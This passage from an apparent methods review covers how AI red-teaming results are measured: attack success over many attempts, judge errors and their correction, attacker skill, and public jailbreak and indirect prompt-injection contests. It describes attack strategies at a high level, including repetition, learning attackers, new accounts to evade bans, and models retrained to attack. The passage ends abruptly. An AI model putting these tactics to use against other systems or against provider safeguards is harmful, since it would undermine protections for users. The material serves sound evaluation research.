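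The comparison method in that experiment had an average error of 12.04 points. It puts each goal's measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, so it predicts that a goal with no successes in 100 attempts will never be broken. SABER avoids this mistake because its fitted distribution gives such goals a small chance of success. But SABER's average error rises to 2.1 points without the three of twelve combinations that had true rates above 99%, where large errors were unlikely. Its largest error was 6.1 points. Nine of its twelve predictions were too low, so a developer who relied on them would usually underestimate the risk.

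*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a possible explanation for this bias. In Biroli's experiments with small open models, the measured exponent a rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, so the surviving share fell more steeply on a logarithmic plot as attempts accumulated. If a were constant, the plot would be a straight line. Biroli replaces the beta distribution with one that has fewer nearly impossible goals. In predictions of the surviving share for up to 10,000 attempts on two Qwen models, the new formula was off by a factor of about 1.2, and the beta distribution by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

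Biroli's fit used 300 responses to each of 100 variations of every request, far more data than SABER requires. The main judge was also unreliable, since human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the successes it recorded on one model. But the new formula still predicted better with a stricter judge, so the objection to a fixed exponent does not depend on the unreliable judge.

A curve fitted to 100 attempts can't show whether the hardest goals are very hard or impossible. The beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so it implies that ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. The SABER paper describes an alternative in which a fraction π of the goals can never succeed, perhaps because a filter always blocks them, and ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. A goal with p = 0 and a goal with p = 1 in 100,000 will both almost certainly show no successes in 100 attempts. The difference between them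 has little effect on a forecast for 1,000 attempts but a large effect on one for a million.

The composition of the list matters in the same way. Once the attacker has broken nearly every goal on a finite list, the rest of the curve depends on the hardest goal, so it describes the list rather than the wider distribution of goals. Biroli shows this dependence by repeating the analysis on random subsets.

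A model tested on a few thousand requests may answer millions once it is deployed. A behaviour that occurs once in a million requests will probably not appear in the test, but it will occur about ten times in ten million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test request would produce the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability was too small for the behaviour to appear in a few samples. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of requests increases, and used this to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

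Their forecasts of whether a behaviour will appear anywhere in deployment depend on the requests most likely to produce it, while SABER's forecasts of how many goals a persistent attacker will fail to achieve depend on the goals with the lowest success probabilities. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example if it resists almost every request but has a few weak spots that millions of users will eventually find.

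### One attempt compared with 392

Published comparisons sometimes give one attack many more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established one called GCG. For GCG, the original researchers generated a single response per request at the end of the attack's search. For their own method, they generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one.

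A request with only a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 attempts, taken from the 500 candidates its search produces along the way.

Repeated attempts also explain why the settings seemed to matter so much. In the temperature experiments on two Llama 2 models, the success rate of a single attempt hardly changed at most temperatures, but the success rate with 49 attempts rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success on each attempt, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

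Repeating an unaltered request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. In a large comparison, Chu and colleagues gave 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request but sent the unaltered requests only once, as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests unaltered to Llama 2 7B chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The best attack in the earlier comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

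The two figures come from different judges, so the remaining 5 points mean little. The harmless and borderline requests on the list also make repetition look more effective than it is. Repetition alone is much less effective on less compliant models. With 500 attempts on each of three models from 2024, Hughes and colleagues' random variations had 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of repeating the unaltered request. Every new attack should therefore have to beat plain repetition with an equal number of attempts, but plain repetition is not a substitute for stronger attacks.

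### Counting computation or effort

Two attackers can make the same number of attempts with very different amounts of effort. One attempt may consist of sending a stored text, while another requires hours of computation to prepare. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the attacker's budget in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. It adds up the operations used by the target, the judge and any model that helps the attacker, and plots the success rate against the total.

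On a language model without safety training, all three attacks reached a 100% attack success rate (ASR) within ten steps, but the least efficient attack needed 6.4 times as much computation as the most efficient one to reach 50%. Measuring computation also showed that, against one attack, a Qwen model with additional safety training was easier to break than the version without the additional training at small compute budgets, but harder to break at large ones.

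Measuring an attacker's effort by computation can make larger models look more resistant than they are, because they use more computation for every response. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the computation needed to break half of the goals with GCG rose 20-fold between the smallest and the largest of three Qwen models. But the largest model was about 15 times the size of the smallest, and the computation per step in this attack is roughly proportional to model size, so most of the increase would have appeared even if the attacker had needed the same number of steps. Resistance did improve somewhat, since the success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%.

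An attacker who uses a commercial service pays the provider's price rather than the cost of the computation, so money is the more natural unit for measuring the attacker's effort. Hughes and colleagues put the price of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o at $9, for a success rate of 50%. Testers also use money to express how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

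A third measure is the average number of attempts until the first success. PRISM Eval, an organisation that tests language models, used it in *LLM Robustness Leaderboard v1* (2025), a report for the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its automated attacker reached an ASR of 100% on 37 of 41 models, so the success rate barely distinguished them, but the average number of attempts differed between models by a factor of more than 300.

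This measure can still distinguish between attacks when ASR has reached its ceiling. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two attacks on an undefended Llama model achieved 95% and 89% of goals within 100 attempts. For the goals that each attack achieved, the median number of attempts to the first success was below two for the first attack and above ten for the second.

The hardest goals can dominate an average over goals, though. A goal with success probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. If p follows a beta distribution whose parameter a is at most 1, the average of 1/p over all goals is infinite. In ten of SABER's twelve fitted distributions, a was below 1. Any finite average in such a case depends on where the tester stopped and how the calculation treats goals the attacker never achieved. A median is safer, as is the number of attempts needed to achieve a stated share of goals,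 which SABER can also predict. In one of its tests, the attacker needed 484 attempts per goal to reach 95%, and the prediction from 200 attempts was 466. In another, the true number was 320 and the prediction was 382.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N and the SABER law both assume that each attempt at a goal has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. A flaw in the test can break this assumption without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks had sent the same text 100 times to a target at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Apart from small variations in the server's arithmetic, the 100 attempts were in effect one attempt. They raised the temperature, reran the experiments, and now recommend counting the distinct responses to each goal.

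Even at higher temperatures, getting several responses to the same text is not equivalent to getting responses to several texts. Suppose that 10% of the variations of a request always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sends 100 variations will almost certainly succeed, while one who sends a single variation 100 times has a 10% chance. Real targets lie between this extreme and full independence. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful variations again, the variations worked about 20% of the time. Biroli therefore counts the variations and the responses to each separately, and finds that increasing either helps about equally at first, but that additional responses to the same variation eventually help less and less.

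How much repetition helps the attacker can also depend on the defence. In the defence that stopped 99.8% of attempts in Zhang and colleagues' test, the target judges the request before answering it. Since this judgement is sampled, it can vary between attempts, and repeating the same request gives the attacker another chance of getting it through. With a separate filter that always gives the same result for the same text, the attacker has to find a different text. Zhang and colleagues recommend separating the judgement from the target, but did not measure how much this slows the system or how often it leads to harmless requests being refused.

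Attackers who learn can do better than the formulas predict. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested programs that choose from a collection of known attacks and learn which ones to favour. Limited to the ten weakest attacks in the collection, these programs averaged a success rate of about 50% across 15 target models, compared with about 20% for a program that chose at random. A forecast based on random attempts would have greatly underestimated such an attacker. Learning also links the attacker's results across goals, since what works on one goal may work on the next.

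Account bans have the opposite effect. Suppose that a provider closes the attacker's account after each failed attempt with probability q. The probability that the attacker achieves the goal before losing the account is

p / (p + q − pq).

With p = 1% and q = 5%, the attacker's chance of success is about 17%, however many attempts they planned. Without bans, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance. Bans help most against attacks that need a very large number of attempts to succeed. But an attacker who can easily open new accounts recovers most of the lost attempts, and bans don't affect someone who runs an open model on their own computer. Whether ASR@1000 describes a realistic threat therefore depends on how well the provider detects repeated failures and links accounts belonging to the same person, neither of which is measured by a test that exempts attackers from bans.

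## Errors by the judge

The formulas so far assume a judge that is always right. Real judges overlook some successes and record others that never happened. For a well-defended target, these errors can be more common than true successes.

### How judges decide

The cheapest judge is a keyword rule, which searches the response for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and records a successful attack if it finds none. It wrongly counts a refusal in unfamiliar words as a success, and a harmful answer that begins with an apology as a failure. Testers can also use a classifier trained on examples of harmful and harmless responses, or give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging success. Human judgments are usually the standard for checking these three methods, but people are too slow and expensive to read every response in a large test.

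People's verdicts also depend on the success criterion, so labellers who use different criteria will disagree even if none of them makes a mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, the labellers counted a response as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if the malicious code it wrote wouldn't run. Measuring how much damage an attacker could do requires a stricter criterion.

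The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rule-based judge scored an attack as successful on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge scored it as successful on 64% and 36%, respectively.

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuine successes that the judge records as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine failures that it records as successes. A perfect judge has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%.

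### The expected measured rate

Suppose the attacker makes one attempt at each goal, and a share α of these attempts genuinely succeeds. The judge records a share TPR of the successes, and it also records a share FPR of the remaining 1 − α as successes. Together these give

expected measured ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that one judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the expected measured success rate is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The judge makes equally many errors on both, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal that most of its errors on the first are missed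 successes, while most on the second are failed attacks counted as successes.

False positives and false negatives cancel when the true success rate α equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). The judge overstates the success rate when α is below that point and understates it when α is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for model judges in general. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the errors cancel at a true success rate of about 17%.

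### Errors when successes are rare

The table shows what that judge would report for targets of different strength.

| True success rate | Expected measured rate | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 17% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |

At a true rate of 1%, 10,000 attempts contain 100 successes, of which the judge records 90. It also records 2% of the 9,900 failures as successes, which adds 198 false ones. More than two thirds of the recorded successes are therefore false, even though the judge labels about 98% of the responses correctly. If a developer then cut the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.1%.

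This effect is easy to underestimate. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, checked its judges against 279 conversations labelled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity. It estimated an FPR of about 12% and a TPR of about 85%, and concluded that the measured ASR should be off by about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula above, the bias is that small only for true rates between about 35% and 54%. A target that never misbehaved would have an expected measured rate of 12%.

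When success rates are low, the best protection against the judge's errors is to have people read every recorded success, as Hughes and colleagues did in their experiments with random variations. In the example, reviewers would read 288 responses instead of 10,000 and confirm 90 of them, for a rate of 0.9%. The ten missed successes are much harder to find because they are among the 9,712 responses that the judge recorded as failures. A random sample of 500 of those would contain an average of about 0.5 missed successes.

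### False successes over many attempts

With ASR@N, every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Against a target that never complies, the probability of at least one false success at a goal is

1 − (1 − FPR)^N,

if the errors are independent. With an FPR of 2%, this is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for 100. Even an FPR of 0.1% produces a false success at 63% of goals after 1,000 attempts.

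Missed successes matter less as N grows, because the judge needs to detect only one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the judge misses 10% of successes, the measured ASR@100 is 99.0% instead of 99.4%. When N is large, the judge's errors therefore mostly raise the measured rate.

In practice the errors are not independent. A judge that misreads one refusal of a request will often misread similar refusals of the same request, so the false successes affect fewer goals than the formula predicts.

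*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives an example of the inflation. Of the attacks compared on Google's small Gemma-3-1B model, random variations had the highest recorded success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by its precision, the share of recorded successes that people confirmed. This correction is too harsh for a goal with several recorded successes, because the attack succeeded if even one of them is genuine. The paper recommends collecting several recorded successes per goal instead of stopping at the first. This helps against scattered errors, but not against a judge that keeps misreading the same kind of refusal.

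### Tests of judges on attacked models

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the judge alone affects the results of Garak, a widely used open-source program that runs known attacks against a model and reports a success rate for each kind. The study ran 25 categories of attack against three models, with up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per model, and collected about 23,000 responses. Garak's own judges, which are mostly keyword and pattern rules, scored these responses, and the language model Grok 4.1, given general instructions, scored the same ones.

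The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six. In the "Misleading" category, they disagreed on 97%.

To find out which judge was better, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, score the responses in the 22 unstable categories. Grok agreed with it on 89% of responses and Garak's rules on 72%. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but GPT-5.2 also makes mistakes. When the first author labelled 200 responses by hand, GPT-5.2 had wrongly marked ten as successes and missed four real ones. Because Grok and GPT-5.2 are both language models, they may also make the same mistakes, which would inflate the 89%. Still, the rules' worst failures are too large for GPT-5.2's mistakes to explain. In the category for malicious software, the rules agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 21% of responses.

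Garak's rules did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories, and agreement with GPT-5.2 was highest when Grok replaced the rules in only 17. Replacing the rules in just the few categories with the most to gain raised agreement from 72% to 82% for an extra 15 cents per scan.

According to the paper's abstract, reported rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. This is closer to a worst case than a typical error, because the margin equals the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagree, as if every disagreement went in the same direction. False and missed successes partly cancel in a success rate, so the actual difference will usually be smaller.

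*A Coin Flip for Safety* comes to the harsher conclusion that four automated judges did little better than guessing. People labelled 6,642 responses that four open models had given to HarmBench requests, with and without attacks, and the judges scored a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. The classifier published with HarmBench correctly classified 45% of one Llama model's responses to unaltered requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

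The comparison with a coin flip is misleading about judges in general, because the labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already recorded as successes. The set therefore lacked the obvious refusals, which almost any judge gets right, and the other judge had already misclassified every harmless response in it. The four judges would almost certainly have been right much more often if they had been tested on all the responses from an attack.

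The study is better evidence about how many recorded successes are genuine. By its counts, people judged 1,437 of the first judge's recorded successes harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% were genuine. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) A judge can have low precision without being terrible. The judge in the table has an FPR of only 2%, but its precision would be 31% at a true rate of 1%.

### Random disagreement and bias

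A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same response, as Larsen observed. Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces these errors only on responses that the judge usually reads correctly. If the judge has a 20% chance of misreading a response, independently each time, the majority of five verdicts is wrong only 6% of the time. If the chance is 80%, because the judge usually misreads responses of that kind, the majority is wrong 94% of the time.

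Repeating the whole test doesn't remove the bias caused by the judge's errors, even if those errors are random. Suppose a judge reverses a random 2% of its verdicts, and the true success rate is 1%. Because there are 99 failures for every success, most of the reversed verdicts are failures counted as successes, and the measured rate is about 3%. With more reruns, the average gets closer to 3%, not to 1%.

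Consistent results don't prove that a judge is accurate, because a judge that recorded every response as a success would be perfectly consistent. *LatentBreak* (2025), a paper on a new attack, reports that success rates varied little over three random seeds and concludes from this that the HarmBench classifier is "highly consistent, making it a reliable choice for evaluation".

Combining judges should help if they make different mistakes, but the evidence so far is discouraging. When Erez and colleagues took the majority verdict of three language models, it agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88.1% of responses, slightly less often than Grok alone did. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests but were mostly wrong according to the human labels. When three of the four judges were wrong, the fourth usually was too.

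### Correcting the measured rate

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for α gives a corrected rate:

corrected ASR = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the measured rate of 2.88% in the earlier example, the corrected rate is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

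The tester has to estimate both error rates by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of responses, which adds uncertainty. Let r be the measured rate from n responses, and let the sample contain m₀ genuine failures and m₁ genuine successes. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

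The first term in the brackets comes from the ordinary luck of the test, and the other two from not knowing the FPR and TPR exactly. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² magnifies all three, so the correction becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell successes from failures.

With 1,000 judged responses and 100 labelled responses of each kind, the corrected rate of 1% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If the error rates were known exactly, the standard error would be 0.6 points. Nearly all the added uncertainty comes from estimating the FPR. If the judge had misread three of the 100 labelled failures instead of two, the corrected rate would have been slightly negative. When successes are rare, the tester should therefore use most of the labelling budget on failures. With 1,000 labelled failures, the standard error falls to 0.8 points.

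A company that only needs to know whether the true rate is below some limit can adjust the limit instead of the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit t on the true rate into a limit on the measured rate, FPR + (TPR − FPR) · t, and then lowers it to allow for chance. For t = 5% and the same judge, the converted limit is 6.4%. With 10,000 judged responses and known error rates, keeping the risk of wrongly passing an unsafe target at about 5% means lowering the limit to 6.0%. If the error rates are instead estimated from 100 labelled responses of each kind, the limit drops to 4.2%. The target then needs a true rate of about 2.5%, half the official limit, to have an even chance of passing. The paper calls the loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap".

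### When error rates differ between targets or attacks

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when successes are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, provided the judge's error rates depend only on whether a response is a genuine success. If this holds, testers could measure the error rates once and reuse them for every target. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption in adversarial evaluations.

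Some models refuse in ways that confuse judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. They rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add meaningless strings of characters to a request may also produce confused responses that a judge mistakes for compliance.

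Correcting with the wrong error rates can make a comparison worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the tester corrects both systems in the example, with measured rates of 0.46 and 0.60, using the average error rates, a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%. The corrected rates are 0.38 and 0.62. Both true rates are 0.50, so the correction has widened a false gap of 14 points to 23. Using each system's own error rates gives 0.50 for both.

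*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data on the accuracy of models' answers to biology questions. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, because the judge could hardly tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones.

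An alternative called prediction-powered inference works better with weak judges. It starts with the success rate from human labels on a sample of the target's own responses. It then adjusts that rate based on the difference between the judge's rates on the full test and on the sample, giving the adjustment little weight if the judge is poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, this method put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at about three times its true size. For such cases, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than looking for a better formula.

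Some attacks use the judge's verdicts as feedback. In *ATTCK-R*, for example, the same judge guides the attacker during the conversation and decides at the end whether the attack succeeded. An attacker that keeps whatever gets a favourable verdict will collect the judge's mistakes along with real successes, so the judge's error rate on ordinary responses is likely to understate how often it errs on the attack's responses. A tester should therefore measure the error rate by labelling responses from the finished attack. A tester can also use a different judge for the final verdict, although it may share some of the same weaknesses.

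Labelling responses separately for every target and attack takes a lot of work. Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labelled responses when the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and the measured rate is 30%. Comparing three targets under five attacks would then require 3,000 labels.

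## The skill of the attacker

Two teams can test the same target with the same goals, the same number of attempts and a perfect judge, yet get different success rates because one team is better at attacking. Evaluators can separate this lasting skill from luck using the scores of many attackers, but not using a single score.

### How much of a score carries over

Suppose a large group of attackers each make one attempt at 50 goals, and every attacker gets a fresh random selection of goals. Their average success rate is 30%, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If luck is unrelated to skill, the variances add:

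variance of observed scores = variance of skill + variance of luck.

The left side is 10², or 100. An attacker with a true success rate of 30% has a luck variance of 0.3 × 0.7/50 = 0.0042, or 42 squared percentage points. That leaves 58 for skill, which is about 0.6 of the total variance. Psychologists call this share the reliability of a test.

Reliability also predicts how an attacker will do next time:

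expected next score = average + reliability × (observed score − average).

Someone who scored 50% should therefore score about 30 + 0.58 × 20, or 42%, on 50 new goals, and someone who scored 10% should rise to about 18%. This regression to the mean happens because the attackers with the highest scores tend to have had good luck as well as high skill, and the luck doesn't carry over. The prediction is an average, and about a third of the attackers who scored 50% would land more than 8 points away from 42%.

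When a company invites its best attackers back to test a new version of its chatbot, their average success rate can fall from 50% to 42% even if the new version is no safer than the old one. The company can easily mistake this drop for an improvement in safety. To avoid the mistake, it can have the same people attack both versions, with new goals for the old one.

Longer tests are more reliable because the effect of luck on scores shrinks as the number of goals grows, while differences in skill remain. In the example, reliability is 0.22 with 10 goals, 0.85 with 200, and 0.9 with about 330. A tester can also estimate reliability without assuming a formula for luck, by giving every attacker two separate sets of goals and correlating the two scores. If an attacker attempts both sets on the same day and against the same target, a good day or a knack for that target can raise both scores and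 be mistaken for skill. Using different days and targets for the two sets avoids both problems.

### A five-way tie

The best-documented large contest between attackers is the UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems, organised it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The targets were AI agents, which can act through tools such as calendars and databases. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 forbidden behaviours from agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed on every behaviour at least once.

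In the results published by Gray Swan (2025), the top ten participants had 8,955 successes together, or 14% of all recorded successes, although they made up only about 0.5% of the participants. Five of them tied on 924, and the other five had between 835 and 910. The average participant had about 31. Luck can't explain a difference that large, but effort can explain some of it, because the leaderboard ranks people by successes and doesn't show how many attempts they made.

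The five participants who tied at the top with 924 had probably reached the maximum score. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant could score only once for each combination of model and behaviour, and 44 behaviours across 21 models make 924 combinations. The ranking probably left out one of the 22 models. Speed decided the order among the five, so the ranking can't show which of them would do best against a harder target.

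Whether the gaps below them are noise depends on how correlated the successes are. The ten succeeded on an average of 97% of the 924 combinations. If successes were independent and the ten were equally skilled, the best and worst of them would typically differ by about 16 successes. The actual difference was 89, which would then be strong evidence of unequal skill.

But the combinations are unlikely to be independent. An attack that elicits a behaviour from one model often works on others, and a participant who has no time for a behaviour misses it on all of them. In the extreme case, each participant gets a behaviour from either all 21 models or none. The best and worst of ten equally skilled attackers would then differ by about 70 on average, and a difference of 89 would be unremarkable. The actual degree of dependence is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but the totals alone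 are not enough to determine it.

The ranking also depended on the scoring rule. The participant in fourth place won $9,262 in total, more than the overall winner's $7,332, partly because some of the money went to those who were first to achieve every behaviour in a wave on a given model.

In a 2026 contest on attacking driving models, scores were similarly close at the top, with large differences further down. According to the *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), first place in the first phase led third by 0.68 points and twentieth by 18.43. Such scores can probably distinguish strong teams from weaker ones, but they are poor evidence of which of two closely ranked teams is better.

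### Fifty people and most of the attempts

A later Gray Swan contest tested indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else.

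Dziemian and colleagues take this to suggest that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, but the figures are at least as much evidence of persistence. If the same 50 people made the most attempts and had the most successes, they succeeded in about 3% of attempts, roughly the same rate as everyone else. They may still have been more skilled, since people who have already beaten the easy scenarios spend their remaining attempts on the hard ones, which lowers their success rate. Judging their skill would require comparing their attempts with other participants' attempts at the same scenario and model.

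Individual participants made important discoveries. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all from one person. Three of the other groups also came from one person each. Successes against two of the models rose sharply when participants discovered such widely applicable attacks. The measured rates therefore depended partly on who happened to enter.

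The published confidence intervals leave out differences between attackers. For scenarios in which agents used tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%, which corresponds to about 90,000 independent attempts. If 50 people made 88% of them, each contributed around 1,600 on average. Even a correlation of 0.01 between attempts by the same person would then give a design effect of about 17 and make the interval four times as wide. This wider interval comes closer to describing how much the success rate could vary in a rerun with different people, while the published one assumes the same people.

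Comparisons between the models are more trustworthy than the individual success rates. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, who didn't know which model they were attacking. The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, which holds the attackers constant. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate both times, at 0.5% in the contest and 2.5% in the rerun. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable by a wide margin in the contest, but two other models did worse in the rerun. Some of that margin may have come from how participants spread their efforts.

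Attacks regress to the mean, as attackers do. Many of the successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them against the same model, because a set of attacks that have each worked once includes some that succeeded by luck.

The contest is now held regularly, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds, with new scenarios, up to August 2026. If the organisers published each participant's attempts and successes for every round, researchers could measure directly how much of an attacker's success carries over from one round to the next.

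### Varying the attacker's capability

When the attackers are AI models, researchers can choose how capable they are. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. The researchers first retrained 22 open models to stop them refusing to act as attackers. The attackers then used four automated methods that imitate human tactics on 50 requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts per request. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

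They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Against any one target, success depended on the difference between the attacker's score and the target's. Write logit(x) for log(x/(1 − x)), which stretches a percentage onto a scale without ends, and let

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

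The median trend across targets was then

logit(ASR) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79.

When the attacker's score equals the target's (δ = 0), the predicted success rate is 31%. It rises to 72% at δ = 1 and falls to 7% at δ = −1.

Panfilov and colleagues use this curve to forecast how well human attackers will do, assuming that a human expert would score 89.8% on the exam. They predict that this expert would achieve about 64% of goals against a target that scores 80%, but only 11% against one that scores 95%. They conclude that human red teaming will lose its effectiveness once models surpass people in general capability.

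Good evidence shows that more capable models make better attackers. The forecast for humans is much less reliable, because it treats a person as a language model with a certain exam score. People carry a discovery from one goal to the next, which the four methods don't do. Training a model specifically to attack could also make it far stronger than its exam score suggests. The paper acknowledges both limitations. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, so safety training can evidently matter more than capability.

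The link between capability and robustness was also weaker in the two large contests. Across the 13 models in the 2026 paper, the correlation between success rate and score on a difficult science exam was −0.31, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.3). Zou and colleagues likewise found no consistent relationship. One possible reason is that the contests included mostly strong models, whereas Panfilov's targets ranged from very small models to leading ones, and a trend that is obvious over a wide range can disappear within a narrow one. Exam scores may therefore be of little help in predicting which of two leading models will better resist a skilled person.

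The attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in the exam's social-science subjects than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that psychological insight helps an attacker persuade a target. But more capable models do better in nearly every subject, so all the correlations were high, and the difference between them is weak evidence about what makes an attacker succeed.

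A good selection procedure can also be mistaken for an attacker's skill. During these attacks, a second model, the grader, scores each response and gives the attacker feedback. Using a better grader hardly changed the success rate over 25 attempts, but it raised the success rate of the single attempt that the grader ranked highest. A comparison based on that one attempt would therefore have credited the attacker with the grader's ability.

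A single run can fail to reveal even a large difference in skill. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which language models tried to break into the same computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. If each had made only one run, Gemini would have won just 37% of the time, the two would have tied 54% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini would have won 8% of the time. The study used only one target, so its results don't show that Gemini's advantage would carry over to another.

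### People against programs

Human red-teaming exercises vary greatly in who takes part. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by the attackers' expertise, their number, and whether they worked alone or in teams. An influential early study from Anthropic (Ganguli et al., 2022) had between 100 and 999 attackers working individually. Other exercises had fewer than 100 attackers or organised them in teams.

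Because attackers vary in skill, it is hard to say whether people or programs are better at attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns against using the average human as the standard. Open competitions attract many beginners, and some participants submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average understates what people can do. Comparing the number of attempts is unfair to programs, because a program often makes orders of magnitude more attempts than a person but may still need less time.

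OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that it outperformed human red-teamers on scenarios from the indirect prompt injection contest. The human attacks came from a finished contest, while GPT-Red wrote new ones, so the people could not respond. The paper also acknowledges that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The result is still a serious problem for forecasts based on general capability, because it shows how much specialised training can improve an attacker.

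GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, kept up with GPT-Red on easy tasks but stopped making progress on hard ones. On easy tasks alone, the two attackers would have scored nearly the same, much as the top five on the 2025 leaderboard were too close to separate. To measure differences between strong attackers, a test needs goals that some of them fail to achieve.

### The best of many attackers

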